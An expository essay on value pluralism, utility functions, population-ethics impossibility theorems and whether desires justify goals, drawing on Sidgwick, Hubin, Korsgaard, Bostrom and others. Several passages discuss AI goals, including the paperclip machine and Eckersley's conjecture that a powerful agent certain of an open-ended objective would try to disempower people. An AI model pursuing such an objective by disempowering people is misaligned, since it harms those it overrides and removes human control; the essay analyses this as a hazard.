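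Sidgwick defined pleasure more broadly, as any feeling that the person who has it finds desirable or, when comparing feelings, preferable. This makes it more plausible that pleasure is all that matters to a person. But then, to find out which of two experiences is more pleasant, we have to ask which is preferable, and measuring pleasure was supposed to answer that question.

The second objection is weaker than the first. The philosopher Franz Brentano thought it would be foolish to say that one had enjoyed a cigar 127 times as much as a Beethoven symphony. Heathwood replies that even if such ratios make no sense, one pleasure may still be greater than the other. He suggests that pleasant experiences are those we want to be having while we have them. We could then compare two pleasures, or a pleasure and a pain, by the strength of these desires. This would give hedonists a common measure,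 but it would not show that only pleasure is worth wanting.

Rawls also considers the reply that economists have solved the problem of comparison, since they can assign a utility function to anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions. But the function only records what a person has decided after weighing her options. The traveller can't consult it to find out whether she prefers Paris to Rome, because it doesn't assign numbers to the two cities until she has made up her mind.

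He himself thinks there is no general method for choosing a plan. People can examine their aims and apply the principles of rational choice, but in the end they may have to decide which plan they prefer. He thinks this does little harm, because principles of justice already limit what people may do to one another, whatever plans they choose.

### Which way the justification runs

People who believe in a single principle often defend it by appealing to other things they value. In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky describes meeting people who think they have found a simple utility function that would make a superintelligent AI safe. One suggestion is that the AI should maximise complexity. When asked whether the AI would care about a mother's love for her children, its proponents reply that it would see how complex the relationship is and encourage mothers to love their children.

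The reply has two faults. First, an AI that wanted as much complexity as possible would look for something even more complex to replace family relationships with. Second, people who valued only complexity would say that a mother's love matters only because it is complex, and that we should stop valuing it if it became simpler. The people who give this reply instead recommend complexity because it supposedly leads to love, which suggests that love is what they really value.

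Sidgwick makes the kind of argument Yudkowsky asks for. He argues that knowledge, freedom and virtue are good only when they increase happiness. He claims that people admire knowledge roughly in proportion to its usefulness, and complain about wasted effort when a line of research seems unlikely to produce anything useful. He thinks hardly anyone would still want freedom if they were sure it did nothing for happiness. And if people cultivated virtue so fanatically that it made everyone less happy, he would want them to cultivate it less.

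A better way to challenge Sidgwick is with a thought experiment by the philosopher W. D. Ross, which Heathwood discusses. Imagine two universes that contain the same amount of pleasure, but everybody is virtuous in the first and vicious in the second. If the first is better, pleasure isn't the only thing that is good in itself. Now imagine two universes with the same amount of virtue, one full of pleasure and the other full of pain. If the one full of pleasure is better, virtue isn't the only good either.

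Defenders of a single value can reply that we tend to mistake reliable means for ends. Virtue nearly always makes people happier, they can say, so we keep admiring it even when told to imagine a case where it doesn't. Heathwood warns that such explanations could discredit all our intuitions about value, including the intuition that pleasure is good. If we trust these intuitions at all, Ross's examples are good evidence that more than one thing matters.

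Yudkowsky thinks people simply have many different values. A mother's love for her daughter isn't derived from some more basic value, and it is a separate desire from a child's love for a parent. Evolution has given people a great many such desires, and we should no more expect to reduce them to a simple rule than to compress a large computer file to ten bits. This is not an objection to utility functions themselves, since they can have any number of terms.

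But a description of what people value doesn't settle what they should value. One commenter on the essay had tried to reduce their own morality to as few values as possible. When this summary conflicted with their original values, they often decided to change the original values. This can be reasonable, as when someone notices that they have been judging strangers more harshly than friends. But each change needs a reason besides simplicity, and a person who ended up with one value would need good reasons for giving up all the others.

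### One scale without one good

Value pluralists think several things are valuable for their own sake and do not reduce to one. Monists think there is only one such value. According to *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism* (Blum 2023), philosophers usually think pluralists better explain how varied our values are, while monists better explain how we can choose rationally.

The argument from rational choice assumes that we can compare two things only if they share something we can measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Bernard Williams called this assumption "utterly baseless". A town council can weigh the beauty of an old bridge against the cost of repairing it, even though beauty isn't a kind of money and the two aren't both kinds of some third thing.

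James Griffin argued that we can have a single scale without a single value. In his view, we first rank things by what they are like, then define quantities of value from the ranking. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method likewise gave Bangkok a utility of ¾ without assuming that Bangkok, Cardiff and Amsterdam contained different amounts of the same substance.

Griffin described his scale as "worth to one's life", and critics suspect that this is a single value after all. Michael Stocker suggests that we can compare lying on a beach with discussing philosophy by asking which would make for a better day, which is open to the same suspicion. Heathwood finds it hard to tell whether Griffin and Stocker are doing more than renaming a value.

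According to Heathwood, whether a theory is pluralist depends on what makes things good, not on whether we can compare how good they are. Suppose pleasure and knowledge are both good in themselves. A pleasant cup of coffee is good because it is pleasant, and a discovery is good because it is knowledge. Calling "pleasure or knowledge" a single good wouldn't explain why the coffee is good. A pluralist can therefore accept that the two goods contribute to a single total.

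Some pluralists reject even this. They think that each good has its own kind of value, because people can reasonably regret what they gave up even when they chose the better option. No one who picks a large chocolate milkshake should regret missing the medium one. But someone who spends the day on the beach instead of talking about philosophy may reasonably regret missing the conversation, even if the beach was better for her overall. Heathwood doubts that we need separate kinds of value to explain this. The beachgoer may regret missing the conversation because understanding is good and the beach offered none. Even a hedonist could say that the pleasures of talking about philosophy are very different from those of lying in the sun.

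If there were no common scale, it would also be hard to explain why some comparisons are easy. Understanding Einstein's theory of relativity is clearly better than one lick of a lollipop. Many other comparisons are difficult, and an agent may be unable to rank some options, but pluralism doesn't imply that every agent has this problem.

### Dividing ten units

Whether an agent with several values keeps them in balance depends on the shape of its utility function. For example, an agent might have 10 units of a resource to divide between x and y, where (10, 0) means giving everything to x.

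| Utility function | Utility of (10, 0) | Utility of (5, 5) | Best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 5 | (10, 0) |
| 2x + y | 20 | 15 | (10, 0) |
| √x + √y | 3.16 | 4.47 | (5, 5) |
| 2√x + √y | 6.32 | 6.71 | (8, 2) |

The first agent has a single purpose. The second also values y, but it always values a unit of x twice as much as a unit of y, so it spends nothing on y. An observer who saw only this choice could not tell the two agents apart.

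For the third agent, each further unit of x adds less utility than the one before. The first adds 1, but the tenth adds only √10 − √9, or about 0.16. If the agent had put all 10 units into x, it could move one to y, losing 0.16 and gaining 1. It would keep moving units until x and y had 5 each. The fourth agent, like the second, gives x twice the weight, but because of the square roots it still puts 2 units into y.

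An agent with a single purpose can also produce a balanced result. Imagine a hedonist who cares only about pleasure and spends x hours painting and y hours reading. He gets √x units of pleasure from painting and √y from reading, so each becomes less enjoyable the longer he does it. He therefore gets the most pleasure by dividing his time equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how monists use such diminishing returns to explain why people seem to have many separate values. We therefore can't infer how many things an agent values from how evenly it spends its resources.

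*Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* makes a similar point about the future. It describes a hypothetical alien with all the values of a typical human, plus a desire to fill the universe with matter arranged to feel intense pleasure. This desire far outweighs the alien's other values, but the alien has no way to fulfill it, so it lives much like a human. If it passed its values on to a superintelligent AI, the universe would become very simple, even though the alien's values are at least as complex as ours.

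Humans may be in a similar position. Most of our desires seem easy to satisfy with enough resources, but a few might not be. For example, suppose an agent's utility is

x + 10 × min(y, 3),

where min(y, 3) is either y or 3, whichever is smaller. Each of the first 3 units of y is worth ten units of x, and any more are worth nothing. With 3 units to spend, the agent puts them all into y and seems not to care about x. With 10 units, it chooses (7, 3), and with 1,000 it chooses (997, 3). As it gets richer, almost everything goes to x.

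If human values are like this, an AI that cared only about x might give us nearly everything we want. It would choose (1,000, 0), which has a utility of 1,000 on the agent's scale, compared with 1,027 for the best division. Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic about leaving a value out. He imagines a superintelligence that wants everything for us that we want for ourselves, except for us to control our own lives and achieve our own goals, and he thinks the result could be worse than death.

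The disagreement depends partly on whether values add together. Suppose the agent's utility is x × min(y, 3) instead. The best division is still (997, 3), but (1,000, 0) is now worth nothing. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* acknowledges that its suggestion works only if values add together, and that otherwise we would have to include some of the values that are easy to satisfy. Freedom seems more like y in the second formula than in the first, because many other good things are worth much less to people who have no say in their own lives.

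### Impossibility theorems

Peter Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems should not make high-stakes decisions about human lives by maximising any utility function. He relies on results from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy certain conditions that most people find plausible. Four populations illustrate one of his theorems. Welfare above zero means that a life is worth living, and welfare of 1, 2 or 3 means that it is only just worth living.

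| Population | People and their welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,000 at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| R | 1,000 at 101 and 1,000,000 at 1 | 1,101,000 | 1.1 |
| S | 1,001,000 at 2 | 2,002,000 | 2 |
| T | 1,001,000 at 3 | 3,003,000 | 3 |

In R, the original thousand people are better off than in P, and there are a million other people whose lives are worth living. This doesn't seem to make things worse, so R is at least as good as P. In S, everyone has the same welfare, and the million people who were worst off in R have more. We can suppose that a million is enough people for S to be at least as good as R. T is better than S because it has the same number of people and all of them are better off. But it seems that a population of very happy people can be at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living. If P is such a population, it is at least as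 good as T, which makes the ranking circular.

An AI that maximised total welfare would break the circle by ranking T above P, which philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion. An AI that maximised average welfare would rank R below P, even though everyone in P is better off in R and the extra people have lives worth living. We could combine the total and the average, but Eckersley points out that weights that suit today's population might make the average almost irrelevant if the population became much larger. The combined function would also still rank all four populations, so it would have to violate one of the conditions.

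The theorem is therefore an objection to having one scale, not to having one purpose. A utility function with fifty terms would violate one of the conditions, as would one that counted only total welfare. Having the AI learn its utility function from people would not help either, because their judgements about pairs of populations can form the same cycle.

Some philosophers respond by giving up one of the conditions, often by accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into an AI while people disagree so much about which condition to give up. He would rather let the AI leave some populations unranked, and he proves that it must leave at least two pairs unranked. For example, if it left only P and T unranked, it would still rank T above S and hold that S is at least as good as R and R at least as good as P, so by Transitivity it would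 have to rank T above P.

The gaps keep the AI from ranking T above P, but they don't make it accept all four conditions. One condition is that P is at least as good as T, and an AI with a gap between P and T doesn't accept that either. The AI also needs some way to choose when it has no ranking. Eckersley suggests that it could ask a human, look for a better option or do nothing, but he admits that none of these is ideal.

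His other proposal is to have the AI assign probabilities to rankings, so that it might be 70% sure that one outcome is better than another. Each complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the four probabilities of violation must add up to at least 1, and at least one must be ¼ or more. In general, if the circle has k steps, at least one condition must have a probability of 1/k or more of being violated.

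The AI could still end up with circular preferences. Suppose it divides its confidence equally among four rankings, each violating a different condition. It would then be 75% sure of every step in the circle. If it always chose whichever of two populations was more likely to be better, it would choose P over T, T over S, S over R, and R over P. A company board that decides by majority vote can end up with circular preferences in the same way. To avoid them, the AI would have to compare all four populations at once or ask for help.

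Eckersley suspects that uncertainty about objectives would also make powerful AI systems less dangerous. He conjectures that a powerful agent that is certain of an open-ended objective, one it can always achieve more of, will nearly always try to disempower others, since they might get in its way. He also conjectures that an agent with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove either conjecture. If the first is true, giving an AI more values would not be enough to make it safe, because it could still be certain about exactly how to weigh them.

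## Are an agent's existing desires enough to justify its goals?

If someone pursues a goal, we can ask why, and then ask the same about the answer. Hume gave an example in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). A man says he exercises to keep his health, and he wants to be healthy because sickness is painful. If we ask why he hates pain, he can't give a reason. Hume thought a chain of reasons like this couldn't go on forever, so something must be desirable on its own account.

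The paperclip machine's chain of reasons is just as short. It buys steel to make wire, and makes wire to make paperclips. It can't justify valuing paperclips by arguing that agents that value them make more of them, because that assumes more paperclips would be better. The same argument could be used to defend valuing staples.

The philosopher Donald Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, presents the problem as a conflict between three claims:

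1. An agent has reason to do something only because it serves the agent's ends.
2. An end can't give an agent reason to do anything unless there is a reason for the end.
3. No ultimate end is rational or irrational in itself.

If all three claims are true, nobody has reason to do anything. The man would have no reason to exercise, because he has no reason to hate pain. Humeans, who think reasons depend on what an agent cares about, reject the second claim. Kantians and realists reject the third. Kantians think reason itself requires us to have certain ends, and realists think some things are worth pursuing whether or not anyone wants them.

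### The Humean answer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows he can do it by pressing a button. On the Humean view, he ought to press it, because what he ought to do depends on his strongest desires. Realists hold that it depends on what is worth pursuing, in which case he presumably ought not to press it.

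It isn't clear that Hume himself held the modern Humean view that people are irrational if they fail to do what their own ends require. He argued that beliefs can be contrary to reason because they represent the world and may be wrong, whereas desires and intentions don't represent anything. It follows that people who fail to take the means to their ends aren't being unreasonable unless they are mistaken about the facts. In an example of Broome's, a man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only through the window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing until the fire kills him. Modern Humeans can call him irrational, but Hume couldn't, because the man has no false beliefs.

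Bernard Williams gave the best-known modern version of the view in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). He argued that people have a reason to do something only if they could become motivated to do it by reasoning soundly from what they already care about. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. He has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, because he wouldn't want to if he knew what it was. Sound reasoning can also add reasons, for example when someone imagines a new job vividly and discovers that they want it.

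Williams later discussed a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care. We can call him selfish and brutal, and say that it would be better if he were kinder. But Williams denies that the man has a reason to be kinder if no sound reasoning from his present concerns would lead him there. For Williams, a reason must be able to explain why a person acts. If a consideration could never move this man, however well he reasoned, it is hard to see what makes it a reason for him.

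In *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), Mark Schroeder defends the Humean view against the charge that it makes people self-absorbed. In his example, Ronnie loves dancing and his friend hates it, so the dancing at tonight's party is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for his friend. Ronnie's desire explains why the dancing is a reason for him but isn't itself the reason, so he doesn't have to think about his desires when he decides. Similarly, a woman can visit a friend in hospital because he is lonely, even if his loneliness is a reason for her only because she cares about him.

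Schroeder also suggests that some reasons, including moral ones, may follow from any desire at all, so that everyone has them. If so, even the husband in Williams's example would have a reason to treat his wife better. But it is hard to see how a desire for paperclips could give a machine a strong reason to care about people, beyond their usefulness in making paperclips.

### Radios, mud and Tuesdays

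The Humean view seems natural when people want ordinary things. Philosophers have tested it with stranger desires.

Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that disposed him to turn on any radio that he saw was off. He wouldn't do it to hear music or the news, and he would see nothing good about a radio being on. Quinn could not see how this state gave him "even a prima facie reason" to turn on radios. He concluded that if desires are only states that dispose us to act, they don't give us reasons.

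Hubin agrees that a disposition isn't enough, but he denies that Humeans ever thought it was. People may be disposed to fall asleep in department meetings or become tongue-tied around celebrities without valuing either. If the radio man is also delighted when a radio comes on and regrets every one he misses, he seems to have some reason to turn them on. But realists can explain this too, by saying that his delight is worth having and his regret is worth avoiding. To test the Humean view, we have to imagine that he wants the radios on but would get nothing out of it, and then we can doubt, as Quinn does, that he has any reason to turn them on.

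His example also shows that a utility function can't justify a goal by itself. We could invent one for the radio man, as we did for the twitching robot, but if his disposition gives him no reason to turn on radios, describing it with numbers doesn't give him one either.

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. When we ask what he wants it for, he says he doesn't want it for anything. Anscombe thought we couldn't understand him until he told us what was desirable about the mud. If he said he liked the smell, we would need no further explanation.

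Quinn's point is about what we have reason to do, while Anscombe's is about what it means to want something. She thought people who want a thing must see some good in it, but they may be wrong about whether it is good. She thought even Satan's "Evil be thou my good", in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, made sense, since Satan could see his refusal to submit as a kind of freedom. So her requirement doesn't rule out terrible goals. If the paperclip machine can't see anything as good, her requirement might imply that it doesn't really want paperclips, but it would still go on turning steel into them.

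The third case, from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is the hardest for Humeans. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except for those that will come on a Tuesday, which he doesn't care about at all. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays and knows that pain will hurt just as much then. Parfit thinks this man is irrational, because the fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to care less about it.

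Suppose a man gives no weight to pain on future Tuesdays. On Monday, he must choose between an operation that will cause 100 units of pain on Tuesday and one that will cause 5 on Wednesday. He chooses Tuesday. Once Tuesday begins, he counts the pain as 100 and wishes he had chosen Wednesday. But on Monday his preferences are complete and transitive, and they can satisfy the other von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms too. A utility function that leaves out pain on future Tuesdays can then represent them.

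Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) defends the man who doesn't care about agony on future Tuesdays. She thinks an agent's reasons depend on its own values, so she accepts that someone who really had this attitude, and whose values were otherwise coherent, would have no reason to avoid agony on a future Tuesday. She argues that this seems absurd mainly because we haven't imagined in enough detail what such a person would be like.

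The example can be read in at least two ways. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street, describes a reading on which the man's preferences change at midnight and he regrets having scheduled the operation. On Monday he may have to arrange for someone to lock him in the hospital, because he knows he will try to escape. His earlier and later selves are in conflict, which makes him seem less like a person with one silly preference and more like two people who share a body. On the other reading, he doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays even while he is feeling it. It is then less clear that he will be in agony at all, since much of what is bad about pain is how much we hate it.

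Street's defence shows that the man's attitude can be coherent, but he may still have a reason to avoid the pain. On the first reading, he knows on Monday that in a few hours he will be screaming and begging the surgeon to stop. Humeans who think that only present desires matter must say that this gives him no reason to choose Wednesday. They could say instead that he should take account of the desires he will have on Tuesday. But he doesn't care about those desires now, so this requirement wouldn't come from anything he cares about.

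### Can we create reasons by wanting things?

The three cases involve desires that seem too odd to give us reasons. Wicked desires raise a further problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) adapts an example from Stephen Darwall. Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes this requires a cleaver, but doesn't intend to use one. There is something irrational about Jo. But if Jo is ignoring a good reason to use a cleaver, then Jo created that reason just by deciding to commit a violent murder.

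Most philosophers find it implausible that merely having a desire justifies pursuing it, an idea they call bootstrapping. The same problem arises with beliefs. Suppose Ali believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. These beliefs don't give him a good reason to believe that he can fly.

Darwall's solution is to say that Jo's attitudes are incoherent, but that this doesn't show what Jo has reason to do. We often judge coherence and reasons separately. Suppose a student intends to go to medical school and believes she must take the entrance exam to get in, but doesn't intend to take it. We can tell her attitudes are incoherent without knowing anything else about her. To find out whether she should go to medical school, we would need to know how likely she is to succeed, what it would cost and whether she would enjoy being a doctor.

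It matters exactly how we state the requirement. Suppose a politician intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. We can describe what rationality requires of him in two ways:

- Narrow scope: if he has this intention and this belief, then he is required to intend to kill his rival.
- Wide scope: he is required to make it true that, if he has this intention and this belief, he intends to kill his rival.

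In symbols, write P for his intention to stay in power, B for his belief, K for an intention to kill his rival and R(…) for "rationality requires that …". The narrow-scope requirement is

(P and B) → R(K),

and the wide-scope requirement is

R((P and B) → K).

Since P and B are true, R(K) follows from the first formula, so the politician must intend the murder. R(K) doesn't follow from the second, which forbids only having P and B without K. He can satisfy the second by intending to kill his rival, giving up his ambition to stay in power, or changing his mind about whether the murder is necessary.

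Another way to avoid bootstrapping is to say that people have reason to take the means to an end only if they ought to have that end. But as Rippon points out in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, we then couldn't explain what is rational about a clever villain. A poisoner who measures the dose carefully is reasoning better than one who forgets to bring the poison. The wide-scope requirement explains this without implying that either has a reason to poison anyone.

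However, the wide-scope view treats all three ways of becoming coherent alike, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* notes. It seems more rational for the politician to give up his ambition than to stop believing that the murder is necessary merely because the belief is inconvenient. Defenders can reply that a separate rule about evidence forbids him to change his beliefs for that reason.

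The problem is more serious if he can't change either his ambition or his belief, because then he can become coherent only by intending the murder. If he ought to be coherent, and he ought to do whatever is necessary for what he ought to do, then he ought to intend the murder after all.

We could reject the principle that we ought to do whatever is necessary for doing what we ought to do. In Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's example, Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, which requires accepting the invitation. But if he accepts, he will almost certainly never write the review, so perhaps he ought to decline. Alternatively, we could say that the politician no longer has a reason to be coherent. Michael Bratman thinks we have reason to be coherent because we have reason to govern ourselves. If the politician can't give up his ambition, he isn't governing himself in that part of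 his life.

The wide-scope requirement avoids bootstrapping because it doesn't imply that anyone's ends are justified. It permits the paperclip machine either to take the steps it thinks necessary for making paperclips or to stop trying to make them. Humeans need more than this to say that an agent's desires give it reasons to act, because a politician who resigns is just as coherent as one who kills his rival.

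### Korsgaard's challenge

Humeans may not even be able to explain why agents should be coherent. Korsgaard (1997) argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that no one can be required to take the means to their ends unless they are also required to have certain ends.

Her argument starts from the idea that a requirement must be something we could fail to meet. If our ends are simply whatever we choose to do, as on a revealed preference view, then no one can fail to pursue their ends. Hubin compares this to the king in Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who claims that even the sun obeys him. When the prince asks for a sunset, the king consults an almanac and promises to command one at about twenty to eight, when the sun will set anyway.

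Humeans therefore have to distinguish people's ends from what they do. Hubin thinks this is easy. In one of his examples, Amelia keeps saying things that start arguments with her overbearing mother, even though she wants to avoid arguments. Her ends give her a reason to keep quiet, but she doesn't act on it.

Korsgaard then asks why Amelia ought to do what she really wants rather than what she is tempted to do. Humeans answer that she ought to pursue her ends. But this principle is supposed to apply to her whatever she wants, just as Kantians say moral requirements do. If Humeans accept one requirement that doesn't depend on desire, they need to explain why there couldn't be others.

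One response is to deny that rationality requires us to take the means to our ends. *Against All Reason* sets two conditions for such a requirement, "reasonable expectation" and "possible violation", and argues that no version meets both. The obvious difficulty for the requirement is that someone who never takes the steps needed for an end may not really have that end.

Korsgaard's own explanation is that choosing an end is different from just wanting something. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, agrees that people aren't required to take the means to things they merely desire. It isn't irrational to want an expensive car but have no intention of taking a job that would pay for it. In Korsgaard's view, people who choose an end commit themselves to taking the means, so if they don't, they break their own commitment. She adds that someone who always gave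 in to timidity, idleness or depression would never really choose anything, and so wouldn't be an agent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises an objection to each part of this explanation. The first is that people sometimes pursue an end without seeing anything good in it, and they can still pursue it efficiently or inefficiently. The second is that giving in to idleness once doesn't threaten anyone's status as an agent, so Korsgaard's second argument doesn't explain what is wrong with a single lapse.

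Korsgaard also has to explain how this commitment leads to ends that everyone must have. According to *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, she thinks rational agents confer value on the projects they take up, and that their obligations come from valuing themselves as potential citizens of a "kingdom of ends". This is Kant's term for a community of rational beings who treat one another as ends and never merely as means. If she is right, even a selfish person is committed to respecting others. But people might value their own ability to choose without valuing anyone else's. A machine could also probably make paperclips without thinking that it confers value on them.

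Hubin replies to Korsgaard with a comparison to law. A parking fine may be valid because a council bylaw permits it, and the bylaw may be valid because an act of parliament authorised the council to make it. If we keep asking what makes each rule valid, we eventually reach the basic rule that courts use to decide what counts as law. The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen thought we had to presuppose that this rule is valid too. H. L. A. Hart answered that it is neither valid nor invalid. People simply accept it, and calling another rule valid just means that it passes the test this rule sets. Similarly, the metre bar in Paris once defined the metre, so nobody could use the metric system to check whether it was the right length.

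In the same way, Hubin says, an action is "rationally advisable" for an agent if it promotes what the agent values for its own sake. What the agent values is a brute fact, neither advisable nor inadvisable, but it can still make actions advisable. He therefore rejects the claim that an end can give us reasons only if there is a reason to have it.

This answers Korsgaard, but it makes the Humean view much more modest. Hubin accepts that an action can be rationally advisable even if the agent shouldn't do it, all things considered, just as a law can be valid even if no one should obey it. He would urge committed Nazis to act against the reasons their own values give them. On his view, an agent's desires are enough to determine which actions suit its goals, but they don't justify the goals. Someone deciding whether to be a Nazi can't settle the question by working out which actions would serve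 Nazi goals.

James Dreier defends a bolder conclusion, starting from a Lewis Carroll story in which a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but not its conclusion. Achilles adds another premise, that if the first premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts this too, but still won't accept the conclusion. Dreier imagines someone who similarly accepts ends but never takes the means to any of them. Giving her the further end of being rational would be useless, because she wouldn't take the means to that either.

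So the requirement to take the means to our ends can't be just another desire. Dreier argues that people who don't accept it couldn't respond to any reasons. This would explain why Humeans can accept a requirement that doesn't come from desire and still reject moral ones, since an immoral person can respond to many reasons. He concludes that instrumental reasons are the only ultimate kind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that even if people need to be able to reason about means before they can respond to reasons, this doesn't settle what reasons they have. Lewis Carroll's tortoise, for example, accepts an argument's premises but never its conclusion, yet the premises still support the conclusion.

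### Intelligent agents with strange goals

Yudkowsky argues more generally in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) that for any mind an argument persuades, there could be another that hears the same argument and does the opposite. A mind is a physical system, and how it responds to an argument depends on how it works. This applies to logical arguments as well as moral ones, so there could be minds, like Carroll's tortoise, that even a valid proof doesn't persuade.

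The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a related claim, the orthogonality thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about how to achieve goals. A superintelligent machine could use all its abilities to count grains of sand, calculate the digits of pi or make paperclips. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple mind couldn't understand a very complicated goal.

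One argument for the thesis is that a planner has to predict each plan's results and then rank them. If a machine can work out which of two plans would produce more paperclips, it can use the same prediction to choose the plan that produces fewer. Learning more about the world will make its predictions more accurate, but it doesn't by itself change how the machine ranks the results.

Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on whether paperclips are worth making. Some realists think an intelligent enough machine would discover that they aren't and lose interest in them, but Bostrom points out that his thesis is about intelligence, not rationality. He mentions Parfit's man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays, and who could be brilliant at planning even if he is irrational. And even if truly understanding that something is wrong always changes what a mind wants, there could still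 be machines that lack this understanding and are excellent at everything else.

Kantians and realists can therefore accept the orthogonality thesis, and the thesis doesn't support the Humean view of reasons. Everyone agrees that a highly intelligent madman could want to start a nuclear war. They disagree about whether he has a reason not to, and we can't settle that by showing that he could exist or that nobody could talk him out of it.

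The same is true of beliefs. We can imagine a mind that expects the future to be the opposite of the past. Each time the sun rises, it becomes more confident that the sun won't rise tomorrow. If we point out that it has always been wrong, it takes this as a sign that it is about to be right. We couldn't persuade it, but we wouldn't conclude that its beliefs are as justified as ours.

Humeans can reply that this mind will keep making false predictions, whereas the paperclip machine may fully achieve its goal. Even if this goal is mistaken, pursuing it need not lead to false predictions or unsatisfied desires. Realists therefore need to explain how we can tell that a goal is mistaken. They usually appeal to cases like Parfit's, where it seems obvious that agony on a Tuesday is worth avoiding. Many people find this as convincing as any Humean objection, but even if the machine had a decisive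 reason to stop making paperclips, people might have to stop it by some means other than argument.

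## Can an agent reason about its final goals?

Bertrand Russell wrote in 1954 that reason is choosing the right means to an end and "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends." Yet people seem to think about whether to have children, change careers or devote themselves to a cause, and they sometimes conclude that they have been pursuing the wrong thing. Several philosophers have tried to explain how this thinking can be rational, even if it always starts from something the person already cares about.

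### Finding something to live for

In *Choosing Ends* (2008), the philosopher David Schmidtz tries to show that ordinary reasoning about means can lead someone to a new final goal. His example is Kate, a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but wants to settle on a career. She decides to become a surgeon, goes to medical school, and comes to care about surgery for its own sake.

Kate can achieve her goal of settling on a career only by acquiring other goals. Schmidtz calls such a goal a maieutic end, from the Greek word for midwifery, because it gives birth to further ends. Choosing surgery was an effective means to this end, so her choice was rational in the sense that even Russell would accept.

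Schmidtz argues that this doesn't make surgery a merely instrumental goal, because people's reasons for choosing a goal can differ from their reasons for pursuing it later. If Kate had become a surgeon only for the prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have no reason to go on. But once she has chosen a career, she no longer needs to find one, and she still cares about surgery. Similarly, a young academic might cultivate a love of writing to help get a university job, and still want to write after retiring.

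Kate's wish for a career is part of a broader wish to find things to live for, and she may never finish doing that. But she need not be devoted to her work or her husband only because they give her something to live for. Schmidtz asks us to suppose that her husband dies. If her devotion were only a means, she would drop it and look for someone else, as she might have done when she was single. Instead, she goes on being devoted to him in particular.

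Kate also plays jazz guitar for its own sake, and a career in music would have satisfied her wish to settle on something. Schmidtz suggests comparing the two careers by asking how much each would give her to live for. Her friends find her guitar playing intolerable, so music would never satisfy her desire to be good at what she does. If no such consideration were decisive, she could rationally pick one career and hope to grow into it, because at some point going without a career becomes worse than choosing either.

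We can still ask why Kate should want something to live for. Schmidtz answers that it strengthens her will to survive, and that she should want to survive because she needs to be alive to practise surgery. This reasoning is circular, but each step is a factual claim that could be false, and every goal in the circle now has a reason. He compares the survival instinct to a launching pad, which a rocket needs at first and then leaves behind.

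But very different goals could complete the same circle. A man who lives for revenge takes care of himself because he has something to live for, and staying alive lets him pursue his revenge. Schmidtz acknowledges that he has shown only how final goals can be "rational as choices, not as ends per se." His method does more than rearrange Kate's desires, since she ends up caring about something new. But it works only for those who want to find new goals, and the paperclip machine already has a goal and isn't looking for another.

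### Making a vague goal specific

Kate's decision to become a surgeon leaves many details open. *Specifying ends* (Richardson, 1994) describes a way of filling in such details that is neither applying a rule nor finding means to an end. If Kate followed the rule "always help the sick", she would have to help every sick person she could. But people's goals aren't usually this strict, and she can want to help the sick without wanting to help all of them on every occasion.

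Suppose Kate also wants to bring up children, and the surgeons at her hospital spend many nights on call. Her two goals conflict if the first is just to help patients. After some thought, she might decide that she wants to do planned operations well and look after those patients until they recover. This is a more specific version of her original goal, and it leaves her evenings free. It also gives her a different standard of success, so it isn't merely a means to the original goal. When a colleague handles an emergency at night, she doesn't feel that she has fallen short.

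Sometimes a person discards the goal instead. In a review of Richardson's *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, Garver imagines someone who wants to be a doctor but finds that law school looks better the more they learn about medicine.

Kate could make her goal specific in many ways, some of them suspiciously convenient. *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson's dissertation, proposes that people should choose the version that fits best with all their goals. Performing planned operations would fit with Kate's wish to bring up children, but working as a surgeon in distant war zones probably wouldn't.

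Sidgwick would say that Kate can't compare her goals without a common measure, which only a very general principle could supply. Garver explains that Richardson thinks Sidgwick confused how general a judgement is with how much authority it has. Kate may be more certain that she should be with her sick daughter tonight than she is of any principle about work and family. If a principle implies otherwise, she can revise it. Richardson also writes that "It is the sovereign deliberator who declares closure", meaning that Kate, not a principle, determines when to stop deliberating.

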